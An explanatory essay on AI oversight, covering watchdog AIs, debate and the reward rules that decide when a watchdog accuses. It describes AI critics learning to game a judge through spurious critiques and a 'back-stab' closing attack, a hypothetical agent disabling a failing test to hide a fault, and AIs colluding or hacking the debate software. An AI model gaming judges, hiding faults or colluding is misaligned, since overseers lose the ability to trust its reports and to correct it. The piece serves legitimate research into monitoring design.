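# Rewarding watchdog AIs in zero-sum debate, and the risk of false accusations

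## What is a watchdog AI, and how is its accusation debated?

A watchdog AI is a system that developers train or prompt to examine another AI's behaviour and to flag and explain anything dangerous or deceptive. The idea belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer fully check. Several proposals add a debate, in which the watchdog makes an accusation, the accused AI rebuts it, and a human or AI judge decides whether to uphold the accusation.

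Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "watchdog" AIs in 2022 to address a weakness in ordinary training, which rewards an AI for whatever looks to its supervisor like good behaviour. An AI might write a program that seems to work while secretly corrupting the development environment to make its results look better than they are. If the supervisor misses the trick, training reinforces it. A second AI, the watchdog, might notice it. Karnofsky argued that the watchdog would not need superhuman abilities in general, because a system that "thinks like" the one under supervision can spot the same openings for deception, including those that people overlook. The watchdog could also have access to the other system's internal states, not just its outputs.

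Karnofsky immediately acknowledged that a watchdog's accusations are hard to judge. When AI 2 reports that AI 1 is deceiving people, AI 2 may be the one deceiving them, and somebody has to work out which. Some disputes can be tested objectively. If a watchdog claims that a certain input makes another system misbehave, anyone can run the input and check. In other disputes, humans have only the arguments to go on, and the arguments that convince them may not be true, either because the AIs exploit human biases or because the substance is too hard to follow. Karnofsky suggested giving different watchdogs different penalties and assignments, but somebody must still settle their disagreements with the systems they accuse.

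Karnofsky's essay for general readers, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, and some of the candidates are manipulative. The child cannot assess them directly, but might get them to criticise one another and then check only basic factual claims. This works only if the candidates' disagreements depend on facts that the child can check.

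### The debate game

A procedure for such quarrels already existed. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
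4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

The last step uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards more frequent. In debate, the verdict supplies the reward. Irving and colleagues had in mind self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, as programs had recently done with great success at Go and chess.

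Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. At each turn the judge learns something they would not have thought to ask about, and nobody has to list every merit of every destination. The debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a statement the judge can assess correctly, and the agent that cannot answer it loses.

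Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far debate could extend the abilities of a weak judge. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can handle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, which includes problems that need only moderate memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in a very large range. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on, until the two disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Twenty splits are enough for a range of a million. A dispute over a very long record of an agent's actions might in principle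 be narrowed in the same way, though Irving and colleagues offer the mathematics as an analogy and do not expect real systems to play perfectly.

The hope rests on their claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in one setting and fail in another. A research agenda of the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), left open whether the claim holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, and whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters surpass them at persuasion and deception. Both questions apply fully to a watchdog's accusations.

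In a small first experiment, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal, six in total. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. Its accuracy after a debate was 74.4% when the program arguing for a false digit did not have to commit to one in advance. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not forge them. A watchdog debate needs similar evidence, presumably a record of the session that neither side can alter.

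An accusation is more lopsided than the 2018 game, in which both agents could choose their answers and even agree. Later experiments have arranged the sides in several ways. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs each debater to defend one of two opposing statements for three rounds and forbids conceding. The arrangement closest to an accusation is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), who had a model solve a mathematics problem and a critic attack the solution. In a longer version, the solver then wrote a rebuttal. A weaker AI judge decided the outcome, and its verdict became the reward for both sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly set a critic against a proposer on code and logic problems to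 test whether debate yields more accurate rewards.

The critic in these experiments is an imperfect stand-in for a watchdog. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, so Kenton and colleagues could compare every verdict with a reference answer. But whether an agent did something dangerous can depend on what its instructions allowed, what it disclosed and why it acted.

### A dispute over a disabled test

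In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software largely on its own, to correct the invoice totals in a billing program. The program has two hundred automated tests, each checking that one part of it still works. After an hour, the agent reports that it has fixed the totals and that all the active tests pass.

The watchdog reads the session record. Forty minutes in, a refund test failed, and the agent next edited the test file so that the test no longer runs. The watchdog accuses the agent of disabling the test to hide a fault its own changes had caused, and cites the record entries for the failure and the edit.

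The accused replies that the refund test relies on an outside payment service that couldn't be reached from the machine it was working on. It adds that the test had failed before the accused changed anything, and that it mentioned the disabled test in the notes attached to its work.

The judge can now check the rebuttal against the record. If the record shows that the agent ran all the tests before its first edit, that the refund test failed then with the same connection error, and that the note exists, the judge rejects the accusation. If the refund test instead passed on that first run and failed only after the agent's edits, the rebuttal fails and the judge upholds the accusation. The watchdog's opening statement could be identical in both cases, and the two entries it cites would be genuine in both. Only the agent's reason for disabling the test differs, and the judge needed the rebuttal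 to find the part of the record that bears on it.

The record will not always settle an accusation. If nobody ran the refund test before the edits, for example, the judge may be left with two plausible stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debates in which judges gave probabilities, so they could express low confidence when a debate had taught them little. Its fallback for the worst case is to let judges decide only when one side has given positive proof. The accusation about the disabled test would then stay undecided, which is safe only if somebody investigates further.

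### Four outcomes and 10,000 sessions

An accusation is true if the accused did something dangerous and false if it did not, whatever the watchdog believed. The judge can uphold or reject the accusation, and makes a mistake by upholding a false one or rejecting a true one. A missed threat is any dangerous session that ends without an upheld accusation, either because the watchdog made no accusation or because the judge rejected the accusation.

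A spurious accusation is one that a watchdog makes to earn a reward, without evidence to support it. Such accusations are often false, but a watchdog that accuses at random will sometimes be right by luck. A false accusation can also be an honest mistake, as when a careful watchdog misreads an ambiguous record.

The following example, used throughout, has invented figures and error rates. A developer has 10,000 agent sessions to examine, and 10 of them are dangerous. The base rate, which is the share of dangerous cases among all the cases examined, is therefore 0.1%. Suppose the watchdog accuses the agent in 9 of the 10 dangerous sessions and in 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, and the judge then decides as follows.

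| | Judge upholds | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accusations | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| False accusations | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 28 | 81 | 109 |

Precision is the share of accusations that are true. It is 9 out of 109, or about 8%, before the judge rules, although the watchdog wrongly accuses only one harmless session in a hundred. Harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more accusations than the dangerous sessions can. Precision rises to 8 out of 28, or 29%, among the accusations that the judge upholds. However, the judge also wrongly rejects one true accusation, so two threats are missed instead of only the one that the watchdog passed over.

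Counting correct verdicts would be a poor way to grade this judge. It decides 88 of the 109 accusations correctly, or 81%, whereas a judge that rejected everything would score 92% and catch nothing. Kenton and colleagues graded theirs with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that draws on all four outcomes. Writing TU and TR for true accusations upheld and rejected, and FU and FR for false ones, it is

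(TU × FR − FU × TR) / √[(TU + FU)(TU + TR)(FR + FU)(FR + TR)].

The judge in the table scores about 0.43. For the judge that rejects everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is counted as 0 by convention. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth also scores 0.

Calibration concerns a watchdog's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts. A watchdog is calibrated if, of all the sessions it rates 30% likely to be dangerous, about 30% are, and likewise for other probabilities. To be useful, it must also give dangerous sessions higher probabilities than harmless ones. A watchdog that put the danger at 0.1% in every one of the 10,000 sessions would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the ten dangerous ones.

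### Training signal or report

Developers can use an accusation as a training signal for the accused. An upheld accusation lowers the accused's reward, and over many such verdicts the accused becomes less likely to repeat the behavior that led to them. Irving and colleagues designed debate for this purpose, and they point out that after training, users can take a model's first answer and skip the debate. No single verdict matters much in training, and scattered errors partly cancel out, but consistent errors do not. For example, if the judge regularly upholds accusations against agents that disable a broken test and openly note it, training will discourage a harmless practice.

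An accusation can also be a report that people act on, and then each individual case matters. OpenAI describes a monitor that watches an agent's work for signs that it is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. In the running example, a system that paused every session with an upheld accusation would pause 28 sessions, 20 of them for no good reason, and would let two dangerous ones continue.

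Reports of this sort are already routine. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of internal monitoring that start with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and then human responders. The company also monitors all outside customers' use of its GPT-6 Astra model when the model operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives two reasons for this: monitoring shows where the model's alignment could improve, and it adds a layer of protection when misbehaviour occurs. Findings about where alignment could improve can guide developers without any verdict being used to calculate a reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during both training and deployment among the company's methods.

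A watchdog that does well in training may do badly as a source of reports, because the base rate of dangerous sessions changes. Developers can plant as many dangerous cases as they like in training, but they can't choose how many occur in deployment. The same watchdog, which accuses in 90% of dangerous sessions and about 1% of harmless ones, would be right in 99% of its accusations on a training set that is half dangerous, but in only 8% of them in the 10,000 sessions. If it learned in training to attach "99% likely" to its accusations and still did so in deployment, its reports would badly mislead readers, even though its ability to tell dangerous sessions from harmless ones had not changed.

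## How is the watchdog paid, and why is the game zero-sum?

Whether a watchdog accuses depends on the rewards for accusing and for staying silent. Under a simple rule, the developer gives the watchdog a reward of R if the judge upholds its accusation, a penalty of L if the judge rejects it, and neither if it makes no accusation. Training favours whichever behaviour earns more reward, so the rule affects what the watchdog does even if the watchdog never calculates its options.

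### When an accusation pays

Let p be the probability, by the watchdog's own estimate, that the accused did something dangerous. Two survival rates describe how accusations fare once the accused has replied: s1 is the probability that the judge upholds a true accusation, and s0 is the probability that the judge upholds a false one. The chance q that a given accusation succeeds is then

q = p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0.

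An accusation earns qR − (1 − q)L on average, and silence earns 0, so accusing pays whenever

q > L / (R + L).

If s1 is larger than s0, solving for p gives the belief above which the watchdog does better to accuse:

p* = [L/(R + L) − s0] / (s1 − s0).

In the 10,000-session example, the judge upheld eight of nine true accusations and 20 of 100 false ones, which is close to s1 = 0.9 and s0 = 0.2. With R = L = 1, the watchdog gains on average from an accusation that has a better than even chance of success, which requires p to exceed (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 0.43. Even with this fairly good judge, the watchdog therefore gains on average by accusing some agents that are probably innocent.

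Now suppose the watchdog gets better at bluffing, so that s0 rises to 0.6 while everything else stays the same. An accusation against an agent that the watchdog knows to be innocent succeeds 60% of the time and earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the watchdog does best by accusing in every session. Over the 10,000 sessions, the judge would uphold about 9 true accusations and 5,994 false ones, so only about one upheld accusation in 670 would be true.

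A larger fine raises the threshold. Suppose the developer wants the watchdog to accuse only when p is above 0.8. At the original survival rates, q at that belief is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and setting L/(R + L) equal to 0.76 gives an L of about 3.2 times R. But the developer has to know the survival rates to do this, and they can change during training. If s0 rises to 0.6 under the same fine, the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.53, and restoring it requires an L of 5.25 times R. The fine also has an upper limit of nine times R. One true accusation in ten fails at s1 = 0.9, so above that limit even a watchdog that is certain of guilt does better to keep quiet.

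The gap between s1 and s0 matters more than either number alone. If the judge upholds true and false accusations equally often, p drops out of the formula. Then, for any choice of R and L, the watchdog does best by accusing either everyone or no one, regardless of the record.

### What a concession earns

The experiments closest to watchdog training use a rule without a fine. Kenton and colleagues ask the judge for eight independent votes on each exchange. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. This is a constant-sum game rather than a zero-sum one, because the two rewards always add up to 1. Subtracting one half from each reward would make it zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

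Suppose that the solution is correct and the critic admits it. Nearly all the judge's votes then go to the solver, and the critic earns almost nothing. If the critic instead invents an objection that sways one vote in eight, it earns 0.125. If the objection sways no votes, the critic loses almost nothing, because conceding would have earned about as little. In the formula, L is zero, so any bluff with some chance of success earns more on average than honesty. Some of the critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, but the reward overrode those instructions. These critics were criticising mathematical solutions, and nobody has run the same training on accusations of dangerous behaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to any accuser rewarded in this way.

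A constant-sum game can give the watchdog a larger reward for making no accusation. Suppose the rewards sum to 1, and when the watchdog makes no accusation, it receives c and the accused receives 1 − c. The watchdog then gains by accusing only if q is greater than c, so c is the threshold that L/(R + L) was before. Treating no accusation as a draw sets c to one half, which is equivalent to R = L.

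The original debate game already had something like this. Two evenly matched agents that give the same answer each have about an even chance of winning, so a false answer is worth giving only if it would win more than half the time. Irving and colleagues counted this freedom to agree as a reason for optimism, since neither agent has to lie. A critic rewarded with 1 − r can't agree without losing, so when the solution is correct, it can win only by making a false accusation. Its bad incentives thus come from combining opposed rewards with a fixed role of arguing that the solution is wrong. Restoring the draw may not be enough, though. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary runs, which did no better than training the solver without a critic.

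Paying the watchdog well for silence can also give an innocent agent a reason to look guilty, because in a zero-sum game any fine on the watchdog is an equal gain for the accused. With c at 0.76, the accused receives 0.24 if the watchdog stays silent. An innocent agent that defeats 80% of false accusations would average 0.8 when accused. The coding agent in the invoice example might therefore disable a test conspicuously and hold back the proof that it had a good reason.

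### The case for opposed rewards

Debate depends on each side having a reason to expose the other. Kovařík and Carey (2019) model this mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In their simplified debate, the question has a numerical answer, each debater names a number, and the two take turns revealing facts to a judge, who updates correctly on each fact but will hear only a limited number of them. A debater loses in proportion to the distance between its own number and the judge's final belief, and gains in proportion to its rival's distance. Any fact that would move the judge's belief therefore helps one debater and hurts the other, unless it changes neither's payoff. If the watchdog and the accused could both benefit from the same verdict, there might be facts that neither had a reason to mention.

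Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both behave honestly, and decided that this made matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply in advance. The judge would instead reward statements that seem honest, and two agents could earn the reward with lies that agree with each other. In the invoice example, if the watchdog and the coding agent were both rewarded for giving the judge matching accounts of the disabled test, the easiest account to agree on would be that nothing had gone wrong.

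Keeping the total reward fixed also discourages collusion over repeated debates. A watchdog might examine the same accused thousands of times, and in many games both sides could gain by going easy on each other. In a zero-sum game, any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, so they cannot both benefit. Irving and colleagues argue that an agent does at least as well by treating every debate as separate.

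Zero-sum games also allow guarantees that hold whatever the opponent does. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one side's payoff is the probability of a favourable verdict and the other's is one minus that probability. If a suitable debate procedure exists for a question, the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that guarantees it a minimum payoff against any opponent. An innocent accused would therefore not need the watchdog to be fair-minded. But the guarantee holds only if the judge can reliably check whatever decides the debate, and a judge who accepts 60% of bluffs cannot.

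A debate can end before even a careful judge has heard enough to decide correctly. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debate reaches the truth when the answer depends on no more facts than a single debater can reveal. If it depends on just one more, the result can in the worst case be as wrong as possible. Their example of an unfair question is one whose true answer requires every item on a list to hold. The honest side has to establish all of them, while the other side only has to avoid helping. An agent accused of doing something dangerous somewhere in a long session is in a similar position if it has to defend every step.

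Sornwanee (2026) points out in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* that the 2018 proposal mentions the zero-sum payment without analysing the game. The paper analyses a related game. In that game, several agents know which of two answers is right, but a human does not. The agents commit to answers one at a time, each seeing the earlier ones, and then present evidence. The human picks an answer, and one of the agents that gave that answer wins a fixed prize. The agents care mainly about the prize but slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Evidence for the right answer is slightly more persuasive than evidence for the wrong one.

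With two such agents, both tell the truth. If the first one lied, the second could give the right answer, win the argument narrowly and take the whole prize. With three agents, all of them lie. Two agents who give the same answer now outweigh the third, so the truth's small persuasive advantage no longer affects the outcome, and the agents lie because they slightly prefer the human to be wrong. The result for two agents also reverses if the false answer is more persuasive. Both then lie, even if they would slightly prefer the human to be right. Competition for a fixed prize can therefore turn a small persuasive advantage into a complete victory, whether the more persuasive answer is true or false. The model is highly stylised, but it supports the same conclusion as the threshold formula, which is that opposed rewards help only if the judge finds true claims easier to believe than false ones.

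Opposed rewards also leave some room for collusion. Irving and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable agent might break into the software that runs the debate and arrange for both sides to win forever. The opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but it might prefer the arrangement. Two sides with opposed goals can also cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Kovařík gave the example of a piece of chocolate that one person thinks is harmless and an enemy thinks is poisoned. Both are happy for the first person to eat it. Copies of one model are less likely to disagree in this way, which is some reason to train the watchdog and the accused from the same model, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic and solver.

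In a post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. They also accept that AIs which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, so their method relies on starting with models that are not yet inclined to collude. They acknowledge that the critic may lie, but at deployment they keep only the solver's first answer and discard everything the critic wrote, so a dishonest critic does no harm as long as its attacks lead to better solutions. That is a reasonable defence of using zero-sum rewards to train the solver, but not of using them to train a watchdog whose accusations people will read and act on.

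### Kovařík's warning about fairer rules

Kovařík later gave a more general argument for keeping the rewards fully opposed. Like Karnofsky, he added a second AI, in his case a copy of the first, to look for flaws that people miss. If it points out something that people accept as a flaw, it receives 1 and the first AI receives 0. If it finds nothing, the rewards are reversed. Because some things look like flaws but aren't, this gives the second AI too large an advantage, so he let the first AI reply, which makes the exchange very nearly a watchdog's accusation followed by a rebuttal.

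Kovařík argued that some changes to these rules would very likely break debate as a safety measure, even though they might help in a discussion between people. Examples are penalising both sides if they leave the audience confused, or rewarding both if they both make good proposals. He imagined a debater that notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by five percentage points but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge.

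Suppose the debater starts with an even chance of winning, the five points apply only if the judge follows the explanation, and a draw is worth half a win. If a confused judge declares a draw, speaking up is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, against 0.5 for staying silent, so the debater mentions the flaw. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, speaking up is worth only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so the debater stays silent. On these figures, the second rule silences any debater whose initial chance is above 45%. It discourages the side that is already ahead from making its best point, because that side has the most to lose from confusion.

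A watchdog under this rule would be least willing to report subtle threats, which are hard to explain and which people are least likely to notice on their own. Kovařík argued more broadly that if the total reward can vary, a debater has to weigh exposing a flaw against keeping the total high. He suggested imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and being wary of any rule that would give them a conflict of interest. He accepted that penalties for confusion might suit other uses of argument, and he was unsure how widely his reading of debate was shared.

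Kovařík's argument does not show that every zero-sum rule is good. A critic paid 1 − r has a strong incentive to point out a real flaw, but an equally strong one to point out an imaginary flaw that the judge would find just as convincing. Kovařík was worried about accusers that keep quiet, and making the rewards fully opposed deals with that problem but leads to more false accusations.

### Demski's reward for conceding

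Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, started from a similar picture of debate but concluded that the payments should not be zero-sum. He worried that a losing debater in a zero-sum debate has no reason to concede, because another misleading argument might be the last thing the judge hears. He wanted the losing debater to be better off conceding.

He assumed that every bad argument has a defeater, his term for an explanation of why it is bad, and that any bad objection to that explanation has a defeater too. In his version, the judge scores each reply as it comes. A debater that refutes its opponent gains 1 point, the opponent loses 2, and either can concede at any time. In his example, a person who has found a $100 bill asks two AIs how to spend it. The first recommends a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends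 donuts for the office. The judge agrees, so the first AI loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge now sides with the first AI, and the second concedes. Each finishes on −1, so the two scores do not add up to a constant total.

The larger penalty is meant to deter lying. Let d be the probability that the debate ends before the opponent can respond, and suppose the opponent refutes every lie it has the chance to answer. If a debater lost only 1 point for a refuted argument, a dishonest reply would score 1 − (1 − d) = d on average. This is always positive, so a beaten debater would always keep arguing. With a 2-point penalty, the average is 1 − 2(1 − d), which is negative whenever the debate is more likely than not to continue. More generally, under Demski's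 rule a dishonest reply raises a debater's expected score only if the chance of refutation is below one half.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, raised several objections in an exchange with Demski. A beaten debater that keeps arguing does not necessarily win. If honest arguments eventually reach a point that has no convincing false reply, and the debate is long enough to get there, honesty also wins under zero-sum payments. Demski's payments can also fail, because the first debater can lie and the second may concede, expecting that if it refuted the lie honestly, it would meet another convincing lie and lose 2 points. And if every argument has a convincing counterargument, nothing in the game separates honest from dishonest debaters. In that worst case, Shah argued, no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions can make honesty the only stable outcome.

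Demski conceded that the advantage he had claimed for non-zero-sum payments depends on strange assumptions, under which debate would probably fail anyway, and that he had not given much of an argument for preferring such payments. He also accepted that zero-sum debate has an honest equilibrium, in which the first debater tells the truth, the second concedes, and neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. But he called this equilibrium very weak, because the second debater would lose nothing by lying. Shah agreed that it could be weak, and that it becomes weaker the more often honest claims have convincing false replies.

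Shah conceded a different point. He had claimed that Demski's assumptions imply a version of "factored cognition", the hypothesis that any question with a correct answer breaks down into smaller steps that a human can check. He eventually accepted that they do not seem to imply it. This makes the case for debate weaker than Shah had thought, but it does not favour either rule for rewarding the debaters.

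Demski did not accept that non-zero-sum rewards must lead to collusion, a worry he thought treats trained models too much like scheming people. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. A model that training rewards only for its immediate result will still learn to betray. He recognised that a model might develop goals of its own during training and collude to pursue them, but he regarded this as a separate problem. So the danger of collusion depends partly on how far ahead training rewards a model for planning, as well as on whether the rewards sum to zero.

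The same dispute applies to the accused in a watchdog debate. Under zero-sum rewards with R = L = 1, an accused that contests a true accusation averages −0.8 at the original survival rates, and one that contests a false accusation averages +0.6. If the penalty for confessing were 0.5, guilty agents would gain by confessing and innocent ones would still contest, as Demski hoped. But if bluffing pushed s0 above 0.75, an innocent agent would expect to lose more than 0.5 by contesting, so it would do better to confess falsely. This is Shah's objection in another form, and it resembles the complaint that plea bargaining leads innocent defendants to plead guilty. A reduced penalty for confessing is therefore safe only if the judge is already good at rejecting false accusations.

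### Paying both sides to be right

Some experiments have dropped opposed rewards. In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, the critic can agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, and both sides can win or both can lose. The critic loses if it disputes a solution that the judge finds correct, so conceding can earn as much as a successful attack. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than when it heard only from the proposer, and it wrongly rejected solutions about as often.

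That is a good sign for critics that are free to agree. However, Elasky and colleagues did not train the models on these outcomes, and Kovařík's problem would appear during training. If a solution is wrong but plausible, the proposer and the critic both win when the critic endorses it and the judge believes them. A critic that learned this would stop reporting the errors that the judge cannot find alone.

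Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two models to cooperate. A conversation agent answers a user, and a feedback agent labels the answer as unsafe, needlessly refusing or satisfactory. If the answer is not satisfactory, the feedback agent suggests how to revise it. The conversation agent receives 1 for an answer that is both safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent is rewarded for correct labels and for the change in the conversation agent's reward after the revision, so it gains when its advice improves an answer and loses when its advice spoils a good one.

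The feedback agent is therefore rewarded for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong, unlike a critic whose reward is 1 − r. On a test of attempts to trick the model, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. Needless refusals on a separate test also fell, from 45.3% to 9.9%, so the gain in safety did not come from flagging everything. Zhang and colleagues had to withhold the reward for improvement whenever the feedback agent's label was wrong, because otherwise that reward dominated and the labels became less accurate during training.

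The method relies on another AI to judge which labels are correct, and this judge has to examine the answers that the feedback agent considers satisfactory as well as those it criticises. A developer with a judge reliable enough to do this would have less need of a watchdog. If the judge has blind spots, both agents benefit from answers that exploit them, because the conversation agent's reward and the feedback agent's reward for improvement both come from the same judge. This kind of cooperation suits mistakes that the feedback agent can help to correct, but it is much less suitable when the accused AI may be hiding something from the judge.

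### Fines for threats found later

None of the payments so far punishes a watchdog for missing a threat that is discovered later. Suppose the coding agent disabled the refund test to hide a fault, the watchdog said nothing, and two months later customers complain about missing refunds. An obvious remedy is to fine the watchdog an amount F. If the developer insists on a strictly zero-sum game, the payments are as follows.

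| Outcome | Watchdog | Accused |
|---|---|---|
| Judge upholds the accusation | +R | −R |
| Judge rejects the accusation | −L | +L |
| No accusation, and no threat found later | 0 | 0 |
| No accusation, but a threat found later | −F | +F |

The last row rewards the accused for having hidden the threat. Let R = L = 1 and F = 20, and suppose that 5% of missed threats are eventually discovered. An accused that acts dangerously then averages +1 if it escapes accusation and, at the original survival rates, −0.8 if the watchdog accuses it. One that acts safely and isn't accused gets 0. An accused that could escape accusation more than about 44% of the time would therefore earn more from dangerous sessions than from safe ones, so a fine meant to catch more threats would reward the accused for creating them.

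The fine therefore has to lie outside the zero-sum game. The developer deducts it from the watchdog's reward without adding it to the accused's, and separately penalises the accused for what it did. Training can easily include such deductions. Kenton and colleagues already penalise a critic that exceeds its word limit, and they do not add the penalty to the solver's reward.

The fine can still do harm when it is kept out of the game. A watchdog that expects to lose h by staying silent about a real threat will accuse whenever qR − (1 − q)L is greater than −p·h. With the figures above, h is 5% of 20, or 1, and the threshold falls from 0.43 to 0.25, so the watchdog accuses more agents that are probably innocent. Also, once the watchdog has let a dangerous session pass, it and the agent both do better if nobody discovers what happened. The watchdog should therefore have no part in any later investigation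 of sessions it has cleared.

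## Do these rewards teach a critic to make false accusations?

The arithmetic in the previous section implies that a critic earning 1 − r should learn to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones. Two teams trained critics under opposed rewards in 2026, and the critics in both experiments did learn this. Both teams used competition mathematics, where researchers can check verdicts against known answers. Neither trained a critic to accuse another AI of dangerous behaviour, so their results apply to watchdogs only by analogy. The teams reached different conclusions about how much harm the false accusations did.

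### Harsher critics and better solvers

Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and two colleagues took their questions from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems. Solver and critic both ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, or the same Qwen model that the debaters used. Training never altered the judge. The team compared four sources of reward for the solver:

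- true labels, which reward an answer that matches the reference answer;
- the judge's verdict on the solver's case alone, with no critic;
- the judge's verdict after a solution and one critique;
- the judge's verdict after a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a closing statement by the critic.

They expected true labels to give the best results and the judge without a critic to give the worst. With the Llama judge, the results for both forms of debate were in between. With the Qwen judge, the results of the four methods were hard to tell apart, because that judge could already separate right from wrong solutions almost perfectly when training began. The solver's accuracy on new questions rose in every run.

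The judge's verdicts got worse at the same time. In the four-turn debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell steeply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly and to a smaller extent. So even a judge that starts out nearly perfect can become less accurate when a critic trains against it.

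Wells and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. The critic had learned to condemn the solution in the harshest terms whatever it contained, repeating that it was inadequate or fell short of a complete proof. They called this the "spurious-critique" strategy. In four-turn debates the critic also learned a "back-stab", in which it agreed at first that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its closing statement, when the solver could no longer respond. In the invoice example, a watchdog doing this would first accept that the agent had a good reason to disable the refund test, then accuse it of sabotage after the agent had finished its defence.

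Wells and colleagues give two main explanations. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, and nothing in its reward favours honesty. It also speaks last in both the two-turn and four-turn debates. Both come from the rules rather than from these particular models, so the team expects similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks.

The experiment is small. The published curves come from one set of questions and one random seed, meaning that the team did not repeat the runs to see how much they vary by chance. The researchers spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the solver without a critic. They also did not test an untrained critic, which would show whether training the critic helped the solver. They present the accuracy results as early signs that the method may work. The evidence for judge hacking seems firmer, since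 the same pattern appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic did it.

A solver can learn even from a judge that rejects most of its correct work, because training uses only the differences between attempts at the same question. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and subtracted the solver's average reward over those eight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge rejects 95% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones, and that four of the eight attempts are correct. A correct attempt then earns 0.2 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so the mean is 0.125. Correct attempts score 0.075 above the mean, so training still favours them. With the survival rates of the running example (s1 = 0.9 and s0 = 0.2), the margin would be 0.35. The harsh critic weakens the signal to about a fifth of that but does not reverse it.

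### Google DeepMind's critics

Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder questions, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role, and learned from both. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed unchanged during training. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the held-back questions. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

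| Source of the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True labels | 1 | 77.3% |

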